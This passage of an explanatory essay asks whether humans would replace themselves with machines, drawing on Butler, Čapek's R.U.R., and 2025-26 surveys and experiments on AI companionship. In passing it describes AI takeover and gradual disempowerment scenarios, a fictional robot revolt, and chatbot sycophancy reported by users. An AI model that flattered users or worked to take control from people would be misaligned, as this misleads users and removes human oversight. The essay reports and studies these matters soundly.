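# Whether Humans Would Deliberately Replace Themselves with Machines, and Why

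## What it means for machines to replace people

The idea that machines might replace people is older than the computer, and it covers several different events. A man may talk to a chatbot in the evening instead of calling his brother. A firm may use software to do the work of its accounts department. Someone may hope to leave their body behind and live on inside a computer. Humans may go extinct while machines continue to operate. Because people call all of these "replacement", an argument about one can easily turn into an argument about another.

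The subject is less remote than it was two years ago. At the end of 2026, the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models work as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and more than a billion people use AI. Methods for making such systems do what their makers intend are still imperfect.

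### What machines could take over

The most personal kind of replacement is when a machine takes someone's place in a relationship, as a friend, partner, confidant or parent. The machine is usually an AI companion, which means any AI system that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, even if its makers built it for something else, as with a general-purpose chatbot. It could also be a humanoid robot, which has a roughly human shape and way of moving.

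Replacing a person's body with machinery is different from replacing the person, because the same person continues, or hopes to. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to change and extend themselves far beyond present limits. Transhumanists call the result a posthuman, a being whose capacities exceed ours by so much that it no longer clearly counts as human. It might be a heavily modified person, a mind copied from a brain into a computer, or an AI with no human past. In the last case, the aim is no longer to improve oneself. Posthumanism, confusingly, often refers to a school in philosophy and literary theory that criticises the idea that humans are autonomous, rational and the summit of nature. A posthumanist of this sort may not want to alter anyone's body, let alone see people disappear.

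Machines could also take over the jobs people do and the decisions they make in governing one another. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert forecasts into three groups. Under the "replacement doctrine", AI does some or most of the tasks that people do now, faster and more cheaply, while civilisation goes on and people stay in the economy, if only as consumers and owners of capital. The "dominance doctrine" concerns the overwhelming power that the first builder of very advanced AI might gain over everyone else. The "extinction doctrine" covers the fear that people will permanently lose control of AI. It includes a slow version in which control passes to AI systems gradually as they replace people across economic, political and social life. This slow version and the replacement doctrine both begin with machines taking over people's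 work, but they differ on whether people would still be in charge afterwards.

Replacement can also apply to the whole species, in which case a successor is an artificial being or civilisation that takes humanity's place. This definition leaves open how that place became vacant, which matters a good deal.

### Wanted, drifted into or imposed

How far people intend a replacement is a separate question from what the machines replace. One test is to imagine showing the people concerned the end result and asking whether they would choose it for everyone. If they would, the replacement is wanted. If they would reject it, but each of them gains by their own step towards it, the replacement is an unwanted result of steps they each wanted to take. People may take those steps even when they foresee the result, since one person's restraint would barely change it. If they would refuse even their own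 step, but somebody or something has the power to override them, the replacement is imposed.

Crossing the two questions gives twelve cells. The cases below are imaginary.

| What machines replace | Wanted by those replaced | Unwanted sum of wanted steps | Imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A place in a relationship | Two housemates each find a chatbot better company than the other, and neither minds | Six friends each stay in with a chatbot now and then, until the weekly dinner they all liked stops happening | A wife confides in a chatbot and no longer in her husband, who objects |
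| A person's own body | A dying woman has a clinic copy her mind into a computer, where she would rather live | A clerk takes one implant after another to keep up with colleagues who do the same, though all of them preferred their old bodies | An army forces implants on its conscripts |
| A role in work and government | A town's councillors vote to give their jobs to an AI and are glad of the free time | Every firm automates because its rivals do, and in the end no person has much say in how the economy runs | A ruler sacks the judges and installs software over their protests |
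| The species | Everyone agrees to have no more children and to leave the Earth to machines they think better than themselves | Couples put off children for reasons of their own, machines fill the gaps, and a people that never wished to die out does so | Machines kill everyone |

Some rows of the table are harder to classify than others, because one person's choice can affect someone who didn't make it. The wife in the table has chosen something her husband has to put up with. The bottom row has the same problem on a larger scale. Some people today would welcome a machine successor, but unless everyone agreed with them, they would be imposing their choice on the rest.

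Evidence for one kind of replacement does not establish another. Suppose a survey found that half of all young adults would rather talk to a chatbot than to a neighbour. That would show how they like to spend their time, but they may also expect to go on living and want children, jobs and a vote. To show that their preference would lead to the end of humanity, someone would have to establish separately that the chatbot takes time from other people rather than, say, television; that the lost time would have led to couples and children; that births would fall far enough and for long enough everywhere; and that nobody who noticed would manage to change course.

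A shrinking population also does not prove that anyone wanted it to shrink, because people's choices can add up to a result none of them wanted. This is the worry behind gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence through many separate handovers of work and decisions to AI. The cases in the imposed column depend on power, so opinion surveys matter there only to the extent that people's liking for machines leads them to put machines in a position to do harm.

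### Butler's letter of 1863

The worry about drift goes back at least to June 1863, when The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. It was signed "Cellarius", but the writer was Samuel Butler, a Cambridge graduate who had emigrated to farm sheep and had got a copy of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he landed. In the letter, he applied Darwin's theory to machinery.

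Butler first argued that machines, from the lever to the engines of the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, had changed far faster than any animal or plant. They also underwent something like natural selection, because people kept the useful designs and dropped the rest. The watch, for example, had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks extinct. People were debating what creature would follow man in "the supremacy of the earth", and Butler concluded that it would plainly be the machine. He wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" by giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves every day.

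Butler expected machines to take over the top position and people to survive beneath them as domestic animals, much as horses and dogs live under people. He thought people would probably live better this way than in their "present wild state". The machines would treat them well because only people could repair them, feed them and build new ones. Butler allowed that machines might eventually reproduce without help, and added that people would do their best to bring this about because it was in their interest.

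But later in the letter, Butler called for war to the death and the destruction of every machine. He argued that if anyone said this was impossible, that would prove people were already slaves and "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage".

It is hard to know how much of this Butler meant. Commentators disagree even about whether he was supporting Darwin or criticising him, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines that reproduce and evolve. The obvious weakness in the letter's argument is that a breeder who dislikes where a breed is heading can stop breeding it, and the machines of 1863 could not reproduce without people. Butler's case therefore depends on the claim that people cannot stop, which he supports with two motives. The first is self-interest, since each improvement is profitable for whoever makes it, and more people every day spend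 their lives tending machines. The second is admiration. Butler's machines are free of jealousy, avarice and guilty conscience, and people come to look up to them as everything that the best and wisest man could hope to be. In the table, self-interest belongs in the middle column and admiration under "wanted". Anyone who now thinks a machine civilisation would be better than ours shares a version of that admiration.

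Butler did not settle on one view. In a second letter, of 1865, he treated machines as extra limbs that people had added to themselves, a view that belongs in the row about the body. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he treated them as parasites. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that Butler now saw the market as driving the process. People work to make machines "breed better and better" because they believe it profits them, while machines even out human strength so much that the body itself may become rudimentary. The Erewhonians respond by banning machinery. George Eliot described a similar decline in *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). Her narrator imagines machines putting the less skilled out of work first and the ablest minds later, until an unconscious machinery runs the planet with nobody left "even to enjoy the silence". This is a serious objection to Butler's admiration, because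 perfect calm is worth little if no one is there to feel it.

### Čapek's robots

The Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923) supplies the people that Butler's argument mostly leaves out. Čapek wrote it in 1920, and it introduced the word "robot", from a Slavonic word for forced labour. His robots are made of artificial flesh rather than metal. A factory on an island mixes the flesh in troughs, spins nerves and veins in a mill, and produces workers who look human, last about twenty years and want nothing.

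Almost everyone in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* has a different reason for making robots. Old Rossum, the physiologist who discovered artificial living matter, wanted to prove that God was no longer necessary. Young Rossum, an engineer, wanted the cheapest possible worker, so he left out every human trait that did not help with the job. By the first act a robot costs 150 dollars, down from 10,000 fifteen years earlier, and does the work of two and a half men. Busman, who runs the business side, says that any factory that doesn't buy robots will go under. Domin, the idealistic general manager, promises that within ten years goods will be practically free, poverty will be gone, and everyone will be "liberated from the degradation of labor". Alquist, the builder, objects that every worker in the world will be unemployed, and that there was some virtue in toil. Domin concedes that the workers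 will lose their jobs, and is not much troubled by losing the virtue of toil.

Ten years later, things have gone much as Busman and Alquist expected. Workmen in America have smashed robots, and people have armed other robots to suppress the workmen. Governments have used robots as soldiers in wars. A newspaper reports that another week has passed with no births anywhere.

The play explains why births stop less clearly than summaries tend to suggest. Dr Gall, the factory's head of research, first says that nobody knows, and then that people are becoming superfluous. Domin's wife Helena also thinks that children stopped coming because the world no longer needed human labour. *Prove You're Not a Robot*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, attributes this to "unknown reasons", which seems fair, since Čapek shows no mechanism. He is much more exact about why robot production continues. In the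 play, the acquiescence Butler described comes largely from the robots' customers. Universities petition to limit production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want more robots for their armies, and manufacturers are ordering them "like mad". When Helena asks whether anyone has demanded a complete stop, Gall says that people would stone him to death, because robots are so convenient.

Then the robots revolt. In their manifesto they order all robots to kill mankind, spare the factories and railways, and go back to work. With the house surrounded, the managers argue about who is to blame, and their answers amount to rival theories of how replacement happens. Gall blames himself, because he secretly made a few hundred robots more like human beings and they have learned to hate. Helena had asked him to do it out of pity, hoping that such robots would understand people better. Busman disagrees.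 He says that Gall altered only one robot in a million, and that what matters is the number of robots, which depended on demand and was never under the management's control. Alquist blames profit, progress and selfishness, including his own. On Gall's account, a more careful laboratory would have prevented the disaster, while on Busman's, some disaster was coming anyway. The play never quite settles which of them is right, because the numbers favour Busman, but Radius, who leads the attack, is one of the robots Gall changed.

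Domin regrets nothing. He says he wanted to turn all mankind into an aristocracy served by mechanical slaves, and perhaps into something "more than man", which is close to what transhumanists hope for. Alquist, whom the robots spare because he works with his hands, ends up wishing for a successor. He is alone on Earth and cannot rediscover the formula for making robots, which Helena has burned. He prays that if there are no people left, there may at least be robots, "at least the shadow of man". Two of the robots prove to be more than a shadow when they fall in love and each offers to die for the other, and Alquist sends them out as Adam and Eve.

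Early audiences of *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* focused on the machines, and Čapek complained about it. An online introduction to the play quotes his reply to the critics that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". The play reflects this interest. Nearly every step towards the catastrophe is something a person wanted, whether for money, safety or comfort, or out of curiosity or kindness, though none of them wanted the catastrophe itself.

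Čapek's play has almost nothing for the table's row on companionship. He foresaw machines as workers, soldiers and heirs, but does not seem to have considered that people might enjoy their company. The factory makes female robots because customers are used to women as servants, saleswomen and stenographers, and Domin's typist is lifelike enough for Helena to take her for a girl. Yet Fabry, the chief engineer, says "Nothing is harder to like than a Robot," and the factory's six managers, who have no woman living among them, show no romantic interest in the typist. By Domin's account, all six fall in love with Helena soon after meeting her.

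## How many people prefer AI company, and why

Many people now like talking to machines, but far fewer prefer it to talking to the people they know. How many say they do depends on how the question is worded, and most of all on which person they would otherwise be talking to.

### What surveys find

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet had used AI socially in the six months before a May 2026 poll by Elon University. The definition was broad enough to include anyone who had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT for any of seven purposes, including to amuse or entertain themselves, which two thirds of the group had done. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when they felt lonely, and 9% had used it for romantic chat, or about 5% and 2% of all adult internet users.

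The pollsters asked 1,000 of these social users whether they would generally rather have a conversation with AI or with friends or family. Of these, 59% preferred friends and family, 11% preferred AI, and 27% valued both similarly. Social users make up 27% of adult internet users, so about 3% of adult internet users (0.11 × 0.27) prefer talking with AI to talking with friends and family. This assumes that nobody outside the group prefers AI, which seems fairly safe because people outside it had not used a chatbot even for fun. Another 7% or so value the two similarly, so roughly one adult internet user in ten values talking with AI at least as much as talking with friends and family.

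People can consider a chatbot a friend without preferring it to human company. Of the social users, 31% considered their AI a friend, nearly three times as many as would choose it over people. And 36% said they would not miss it at all if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters.

The share of users who would rather talk with AI, 11% overall, varies widely with how sociable they are and how much they use AI. In the tables by Rainie and Husser (2026), which share the title *The Rise of AI Companions* with the main report, it was 23% among the least sociable users and 4% among the most sociable. It was 15% among the heaviest users of AI and 2% among the lightest. A single poll can't show whether unsociable people turn to AI or whether AI makes people less sociable. But even among the least sociable, nearly twice as many preferred friends and family as preferred AI.

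Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital asked a younger group different questions, surveying about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if all of the roughly 7% without such a friendship had used an AI companion, they would make up only 7 of the 33 percentage points. So at least 26/33 of those who had used an AI companion, or nearly four in five, also had a strong in-person friendship.

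Most of them did not rate their AI companion highly, either. In most countries, users were more likely to give it a medium rating than a high or low one, though almost half of Australian users rated theirs as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. Users also reported more loneliness than other young people. Gallup's researchers warned that they could not tell whether loneliness had led people to AI, AI had affected their social lives, or something else explained the link.

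Other surveys of young people find higher or lower use, mostly because they define it differently. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) reports that four in five people aged 18 to 24 in Britain had interacted with an AI companion, but that only one in four trusted theirs "completely" or "quite a bit". Young Life, a Christian youth ministry, surveyed adolescents and young adults in 11 countries. According to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026), most of those with a companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. This is a low bar, since most people have a relative they would not confide in.

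In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers by the non-profit Common Sense Media, 10% said talking to AI was better than talking to people, and another 21% found it just as good. Around 80% of the teenage users spent more time with human friends than with AI companions. The headline of Harrison Dupré's article about the survey for the news site Futurism, *A Staggering Proportion of Teens Say Talking to AI Is Better*, can therefore be misleading.

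### AI and romantic partners

People who live with a partner already have company, so their use of romantic chatbots might seem a clearer sign that they prefer AI. *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. Of these, 15% often chatted with an AI that acts like a committed romantic partner, and another 34% had tried it. The share who chatted often was 17% among married people and 13% among those who were only dating.

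Both sponsors have a stake in the subject. The Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University describes its work as fortifying the family, religion and constitutional government, and the Institute for Family Studies exists to strengthen marriage. The report calls AI romance "counterfeit" before it presents any results. That doesn't make the results wrong, but they need careful reading, particularly since the executive summary and the main text disagree. In the summary, 50% of users wished their partner behaved more like the AI, while the main text gives 60% for frequent users. The share who found it easier to talk about their feelings to the AI than to real people is 68% in the summary and 88% in the main text, though both figures supposedly describe regular users.

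Whichever figures are right, someone who wishes their husband were as patient as a chatbot is complaining about him, but doesn't necessarily want to be rid of him. The survey asked more directly how often AI companions replaced specific human relationships, and 54% of users answered "sometimes" or "often". But 68% believed that AI companions enhanced their human relationships, so at least 22% must have thought that AI did both. Men reported replacement more often than women, and a third of the women who used AI companions said that the AI never replaced anyone.

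### Choosing between AI and a stranger

People in surveys like these have already sorted themselves into users and non-users. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, offered everyone in a group the same choice. In two of their four studies, they then assigned partners at random, whatever people had chosen.

The first three studies recruited 1,951 people online. Each participant recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month, wrote a few sentences about it, and said whether they would prefer to discuss it anonymously with an AI chatbot or with another participant. In the first study 75.5% chose the AI, compared with 69.6% in the second and 63.2% in the third. The first study used a different recruitment site and put the questions in a different order, so the fall is weak evidence that the preference for AI is declining.

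Participants also rated what they expected from each kind of partner. On average, they expected a person to be more emotionally supportive but also more judgemental, and the gap was larger for judgement. They expected slightly more confidentiality from the AI and about equally good advice from both.

These averages combine two groups with quite different expectations. People who chose the AI thought it would be almost exactly as supportive as a person and much less judgemental. Those who chose the person expected far more support from a person than from a machine, and no more judgement. The expected difference in support was the best predictor of which one people chose, closely followed by the difference in judgement. In the second and third studies, participants gave these ratings before choosing, so they were not simply defending a choice they had just made, though some may already have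 had a favourite in mind.

The majorities of 63% to 76% for AI are much higher than the 11% in the Elon poll mostly because the alternative to AI was a human stranger. The fourth study by Shi and colleagues asked people to name their preferred partners for talking about personal issues, and "human" could mean anyone, online or in person. At the start of the study, only 25% chose AI, while 82% chose a human. People could choose both, so these figures aren't exactly comparable with the earlier majorities, but that can't account for all of such a large difference.

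In an Ipsos BVA survey of 3,800 young Europeans, 51% found it easy to talk to a chatbot about their mental health or private problems, compared with 49% for healthcare professionals and 37% for psychologists (Reuters, *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*, 2026). The largest share found it easy to talk to people close to them.

| Who answered | The human alternative | Result |
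|---|---|---|
| Online participants, first three studies (Shi and colleagues) | An anonymous stranger | 63% to 76% chose AI |
| Young Europeans (Reuters) | A psychologist | 51% found a chatbot easy to talk to, 37% a psychologist |
| Online participants, start of the fourth study (Shi and colleagues) | Any person | 25% chose AI, 82% a person, with both allowed |
| American teenagers (Harrison Dupré) | Friends | 10% found AI better, 21% as good |
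| Americans who use AI socially (Rainie and Husser) | Friends or family | 11% preferred AI, 59% people, 27% valued both similarly |

It makes sense that people answer so differently about strangers and friends. In a five-minute anonymous chat, a stranger can offer little except kind words, and chatbots are good at those. A friend shares a past with the person confiding, will probably still be around next month, and can help in person. But a friend's bad opinion hurts more than a stranger's and lasts longer. That may be why people who generally prefer their friends still discuss some subjects only with AI. In the Elon poll, 39% of social users had told AI things they would not tell other people, more than three times the share who would rather talk with AI overall.

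### Whether the AI label lowers the value of a reply

In most experiments that compare human and AI empathy, the people rating the replies don't know whether a person or an AI wrote them. AI does well in these tests. Shi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, that estimated the advantage of short AI replies at 0.55 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random AI reply would score higher than a random human one about 65% of the time. In some of the earlier studies, the human writers were doctors or professional supporters. In another, researchers offered the human writers incentives to write better replies, and the gap did not shrink.

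In several experiments reviewed by Shi and colleagues, including one by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), readers were less satisfied with a reply, or found it less empathic, when it was labeled as coming from AI. This can happen even when the words are identical, so people must want something from sympathy besides good wording, probably to know that somebody took the trouble. One respondent to the Elon poll wrote that AI did not care about them, though it was "good at making me feel like it does."

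But an AI label does not put everyone off. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose between human and AI empathy and gave them the kind they chose. More people chose human empathy, but those who received AI empathy rated it more highly, even though they knew it came from AI. This may be because the people who chose AI were the ones who liked it. Testing that explanation requires giving AI empathy to people who did not want it.

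In their second and third studies, Shi and colleagues assigned participants to a five-minute text chat with either a chatbot or another participant, regardless of which they had asked for, and told them which it was. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in one study and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Human and AI listeners received the same instructions to be supportive and empathic. The final analysis included 944 people who had shared an experience.

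People who had asked for AI and got it were the most satisfied with their conversation, rating their satisfaction 1.2 to 1.3 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who had talked to a human. Those who had wanted a human and got AI rated it about as highly as others rated the human listeners, and were slightly more satisfied with the conversation. For people with a human listener, it made no significant difference whether they had asked for one. The researchers also used a language model to score the empathy in the AI's replies, and found no difference between its replies to people who had wanted AI and to those who hadn't, even though the first group was more satisfied.

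The paper's title suggests that choosing AI makes its support better. The experiment does not quite prove this, because the researchers randomised the partner but not the choice. People who ask for an AI may already enjoy AI more, and might have rated it just as highly without being offered a choice. The experiment does show that, once people know what they are talking to, not everyone experiences the advantage AI had in earlier studies.

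The human listeners were not very strong competition for the AI. They were other participants, each earning $3.40 for the whole session, and their messages averaged 15 words, compared with 57 for the AI's. A close friend might write equally short messages but would choose the words better.

### How one conversation affects the next choice

After chatting with an AI, people rated it as more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected, even if they had wanted to talk to a human. People who talked to a human stranger had expected to be judged, but afterwards their rating for freedom from judgement rose by 1.2 points out of seven, more than the AI's rating for support had risen. They did not find the stranger more supportive than expected, and those who had wanted a human were disappointed by the stranger's support.

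The researchers then asked participants whether they would rather talk to an AI or a human stranger about their next significant emotional experience. Of those who had just talked to an AI, 70.1% chose AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had just talked to a person. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that an earlier choice or experience tends to make the same choice more likely later.

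Their participant counts suggest that talking to a person changed people's preferences much more than talking to an AI did, although they present the result mainly as a reason to expect a shift towards AI. In the AI group, 68% had chosen AI at the outset, and one chat with it raised that share by only about 2 points. In the human group, the share choosing AI started at 62% and fell by about 17 points. The comparison is rough, because the first question offered "another participant" and the second "a human stranger", which sounds less inviting. But that change should have made the human option less popular, so it can't explain why so many people switched to it.

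The fourth study is better evidence of a shift towards AI. Shi and colleagues ran it with OpenAI, which gave them access to users' conversations. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned some people personal topics and others non-personal topics, and let the rest talk about whatever they liked. On the first and last days, participants said which partners they preferred for discussing personal issues.

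| Assigned topic | Chose AI, first day | Chose AI, last day | Chose a human, first day | Chose a human, last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

Members of the non-personal group used the same chatbot for the same month, and their preferences hardly changed, so the shift is explained by something about personal conversation rather than mere familiarity with ChatGPT. In the open-ended group, which is closest to how people use chatbots in ordinary life, preference for AI rose clearly more than in the non-personal group, but the difference between the two groups in how far preference for humans fell was not statistically significant.

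After a month of daily personal conversations with a machine, 72% still wanted a human for personal issues. The analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who started the trial, because many dropped out or missed too many sessions. Those who kept going may have been more open to AI than those who gave up. All of these figures describe stated preferences. None of the four studies checked whom people actually turned to afterwards, which is the subject of the next section.

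### Where repeated choices would settle

Even if every chat with AI makes the next one more likely, not everyone will necessarily end up talking to AI. The figures from the five-minute chats illustrate why.

Suppose that people choose again and again between an AI and a stranger, and always get the partner they choose. Let p be the share who choose AI in one round. Of these, 70.1% choose AI in the next round. Of the remaining 1 − p, who talked to a person, 45.5% choose AI in the next round. The new share is therefore

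0.701p + 0.455(1 − p) = 0.455 + 0.246p.

The share stops changing when the new value equals the old one, so that p = 0.455 + 0.246p. Solving for p gives

p = 0.455 / (1 − 0.701 + 0.455) = 0.455 / 0.754 ≈ 0.60.

If people chose repeatedly, the share choosing AI would settle at about 60%, whatever the share at the start. If everyone started with AI, it would fall to 70%, then 63%, 61% and 60%. If everyone started with people, it would rise to 46%, then 57%, 59% and 60%. Across the second and third studies, 65% initially chose AI, so repeated choice would slightly reduce its share. People would keep switching in both directions, but the share would hold steady once equal numbers were switching each way.

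The calculation assumes that only the most recent conversation affects the next choice, that the two percentages stay the same however many chats someone has had, and that everyone has the same chance of switching. In reality, some people are devoted to AI and others can't stand it. The calculation also assumes that the AI does not improve and that the alternative remains a stranger. The percentages come from people whom researchers had assigned a partner, and people who pick their own may be more likely to stick with their choice. The percentages also may not stay fixed, since repeated personal conversations raised the preference for AI in the month-long trial. If 90% of those who talked to AI chose it again, the share choosing AI would settle at 82%. It would reach 100% only if nobody who talked to AI ever went back to a person.

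Suppose instead that people don't always get the partner they choose, and that half the time, someone who wants a person can't find one and talks to an AI. The share who want AI then settles at about 66%, only 6 points higher. But the share of conversations that are with AI rises to 83%, because it includes everyone who looked for a person and failed. Most of the increase comes from a scarcity of people rather than a change in taste. In the terms of the first section's table, this would be closer to drift than to a replacement that people wanted.

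### Why people choose AI

Freedom from judgement is the best-supported motive. In three studies by Shi and colleagues, it distinguished people who chose AI from those who chose a person. Respondents to the Elon poll wrote about it too. One described AI as "endlessly patient and always polite" and as what people would be like if they were happier and less flawed. Others had told AI about sexual wishes, past acts they were ashamed of, or their low opinion of the people around them. But 17% of social users felt judged at least sometimes after using AI, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center.

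The fear of being judged may be partly mistaken. Participants who talked to a stranger found the stranger much less judgemental than they had feared. If people commonly overestimate how harshly others will judge them, some of those who choose AI are avoiding harsh judgement they wouldn't receive, and they won't discover this while they keep avoiding people.

Some Elon respondents confided in AI to spare other people, rather than to avoid judgement. One could cry to AI "instead of bothering my husband" or other family and friends. Another, who had bipolar disorder, told a chatbot how severe their problems were because their family would worry and their therapist might force them into hospital. These respondents liked being able to tell a machine about their problems without upsetting someone who loved them or risking that a professional would have to act.

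Availability also matters, though it often explains why people consider AI at all more than why they choose it. A chatbot replies at any hour, however often the user returns to the same subject. In the Elon poll, 20% of social users said that AI was at times more reliable than friends or family. Many people did not set out to find an AI confidant. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of an online forum about AI relationships, which found that members had mostly formed these relationships unintentionally while using general-purpose products such as ChatGPT.

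Control is probably more important in romance than in friendship. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 people from a Chinese-language online community who were in romantic relationships with AI. Its review of earlier research describes how users can set a companion's appearance, gender and personality to create an ideal partner. Users have to give little in return, and the companion will not reject them. In the Wheatley survey, over 60% of the men who regularly used romantic AI wished that their human partner looked more like it, as did 40% of the women. Among social users in the Elon poll, however, only 16% had customised their chatbot's personality, and 19% had given it a name.

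Users also have less control than they may think, because the company can change the product. In February 2023 the companion app Replika suddenly removed erotic role-play. Pang and colleagues report that users described grief like that of losing a human partner, and that moderators of a Replika forum pinned suicide hotlines there. One of their own interviewees had feared losing her AI partner because of the platform's rules.

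Another possible reason is validation, the sense that someone accepts one's feelings as reasonable. In the Elon poll, 55% of social users agreed that AI validated their feelings. In the 28-day trial, validation was the AI behaviour that best predicted a later preference for AI. Each standard deviation increase in how often the chatbot validated a user's feelings was associated with roughly double the odds that the user would choose AI for personal issues at the end. This correlation doesn't show that validation caused the preference, because people who share more of their feelings receive more validation and may have come to prefer AI anyway. Chatbots can also be too agreeable, a habit called sycophancy, and 35% of the same group in the Elon poll said that theirs agreed with them too much at times.

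Loneliness is one motive. In the Elon poll, 38% of social users agreed that they sometimes chatted with AI just to feel less alone. But loneliness can't be the whole explanation, because most young people who use AI companions have a strong friendship in person. In YouGov's *Latest study on chatbot use in Australia*, the share of Australians who reported loneliness fell from 39% in September 2025 to 29% in May 2026, while people were using chatbots in increasingly personal ways. A rise in loneliness therefore did not cause the growth in personal use, though lonely people might still have accounted for much of that use.

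For the loneliest users, AI may be the only company available. One Elon respondent lived "a very isolated life" because of poor health and relied on AI for social needs. Another enjoyed having "someone" to chat with when bored and added, "I have no friends." Both were choosing between a machine and nobody, so a survey that counts them as users of AI companions does not show whether they would choose AI over people if they had both options.

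## Whether AI companions reduce contact with other people

Someone can talk to a chatbot every evening and still see their friends as often as before. Stated preferences like those Shi and colleagues recorded can't show whether chatbot use reduces contact with other people, but other researchers have studied contact directly. In the strongest of their studies, people saw slightly more of others after giving up AI, even though most had used it for practical tasks rather than company.

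### What each hypothesis predicts

According to the displacement hypothesis, people give AI time or trust they would otherwise have given each other, so they have less contact. Psychologists raised the same worry about the internet in the 1990s. The rival view is that people use AI when nobody else is available, so it doesn't reduce their contact with others. A more hopeful version holds that talking to AI is good practice and makes people more confident with each other.

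| Hypothesis | When someone starts using AI | When someone gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| AI displaces people | Contact with people falls | Contact recovers |
| AI fills a gap | Contact stays the same, and loneliness falls | Contact stays the same, and loneliness returns |
| AI builds confidence | Contact rises | Contact stays higher, at least for a while, because the person keeps what they learned |

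Under all three hypotheses, a survey could find that users are lonelier than other people. To tell the hypotheses apart, researchers need to change how much people use AI and then see how other parts of their lives change. The answer may differ between people, or for the same person at different times.

### How AI could crowd people out

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. They recruited participants from online communities for users of companion apps and by contacting people who had posted about their relationships. The interviews show how AI relationships might displace contact with other people, but can't show how common this is.

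The simplest way AI companions can reduce contact with other people is by taking up time. One student texted her AI companion every night after studying, and stopped playing video games and stopped joining calls with her friends. Only the time she had spent on the calls was taken from other people.

People with AI companions may also start to find human company more demanding. Friends get tired, need someone to listen to them in return, and sometimes gossip. One man had confided in his girlfriend, and the story spread from friend to friend until his whole circle knew it. His AI companion had no friends to tell. A woman who had both a boyfriend and an AI companion found that talking to the AI made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend, and called him "probably the biggest victim of that". He may have listened as well as he had before, but she could now talk to an AI that never got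 tired.

Social skills can fade without practice. One woman said that after constant validation from a chatbot, she struggled to comfort other people. But she also said she had learned from it to stay calm when people lashed out at her, so its overall effect on her social skills is unclear.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, point out that when someone gives their attention to an AI, their family and friends lose company as well. Friends whose invitations are repeatedly turned down may also stop inviting them. This loss of contact could therefore affect people who have never used an AI companion, and could even give them a reason to start.

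Finally, loneliness can lead people to return to an AI companion they had left. Seven of the 16 people in Chen and Hiniker's study had broken up with their AI companion, and five of the seven later returned. One went back after about a year because he was lonely, and thought he would need it less if he had a partner or a busier social life. The companion may have helped to keep his social life quiet, adding to the loneliness that led him to return, or it may have made up for a social life that would have been just as quiet without it.

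Other people in the study gave up their AI companions without much trouble once their circumstances changed. One man lost interest when his exams ended. A woman who had turned to a chatbot after a break-up began spending more time with friends and deleted the app about two months later. The student who had stopped joining her friends' calls eventually ended her AI relationship too. She called it "a trial run" and said the confidence it gave her had helped her make many good friends at college. Her story supports both the displacement hypothesis and the most hopeful alternative, that AI companions can help people form friendships.

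AI companions that act as coaches or guardians may damage users' other relationships more than romantic ones do. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorted 8,207 accounts of interactions with AI companions, taken from posts on seven Reddit forums, by the role the companion played. It linked romantic partners mainly to strong attachment and changes in mood. It more often linked coaches and guardians to "life disruption", a category that includes damage to offline relationships and to personal goals. However, people who write about their chatbots on Reddit are unusual, and the researchers inferred the damage from what they wrote. People who ask for a coach may also have had more disrupted lives already.

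### What happens when people give up AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how AI affects people who already use it by paying some of them to stop. Their 625 participants were Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked the websites of more than thirty assistants and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from any device.

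These people were not using AI mainly as a companion. About 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

Loneliness nevertheless fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. If loneliness follows a bell curve, this would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The two-week group also reported more frequent in-person contact (by 0.18 standard deviations) and a stronger sense of social support (by 0.10). In short daily surveys, they reported interacting with more people than the one-day group, and this difference grew over the two weeks.

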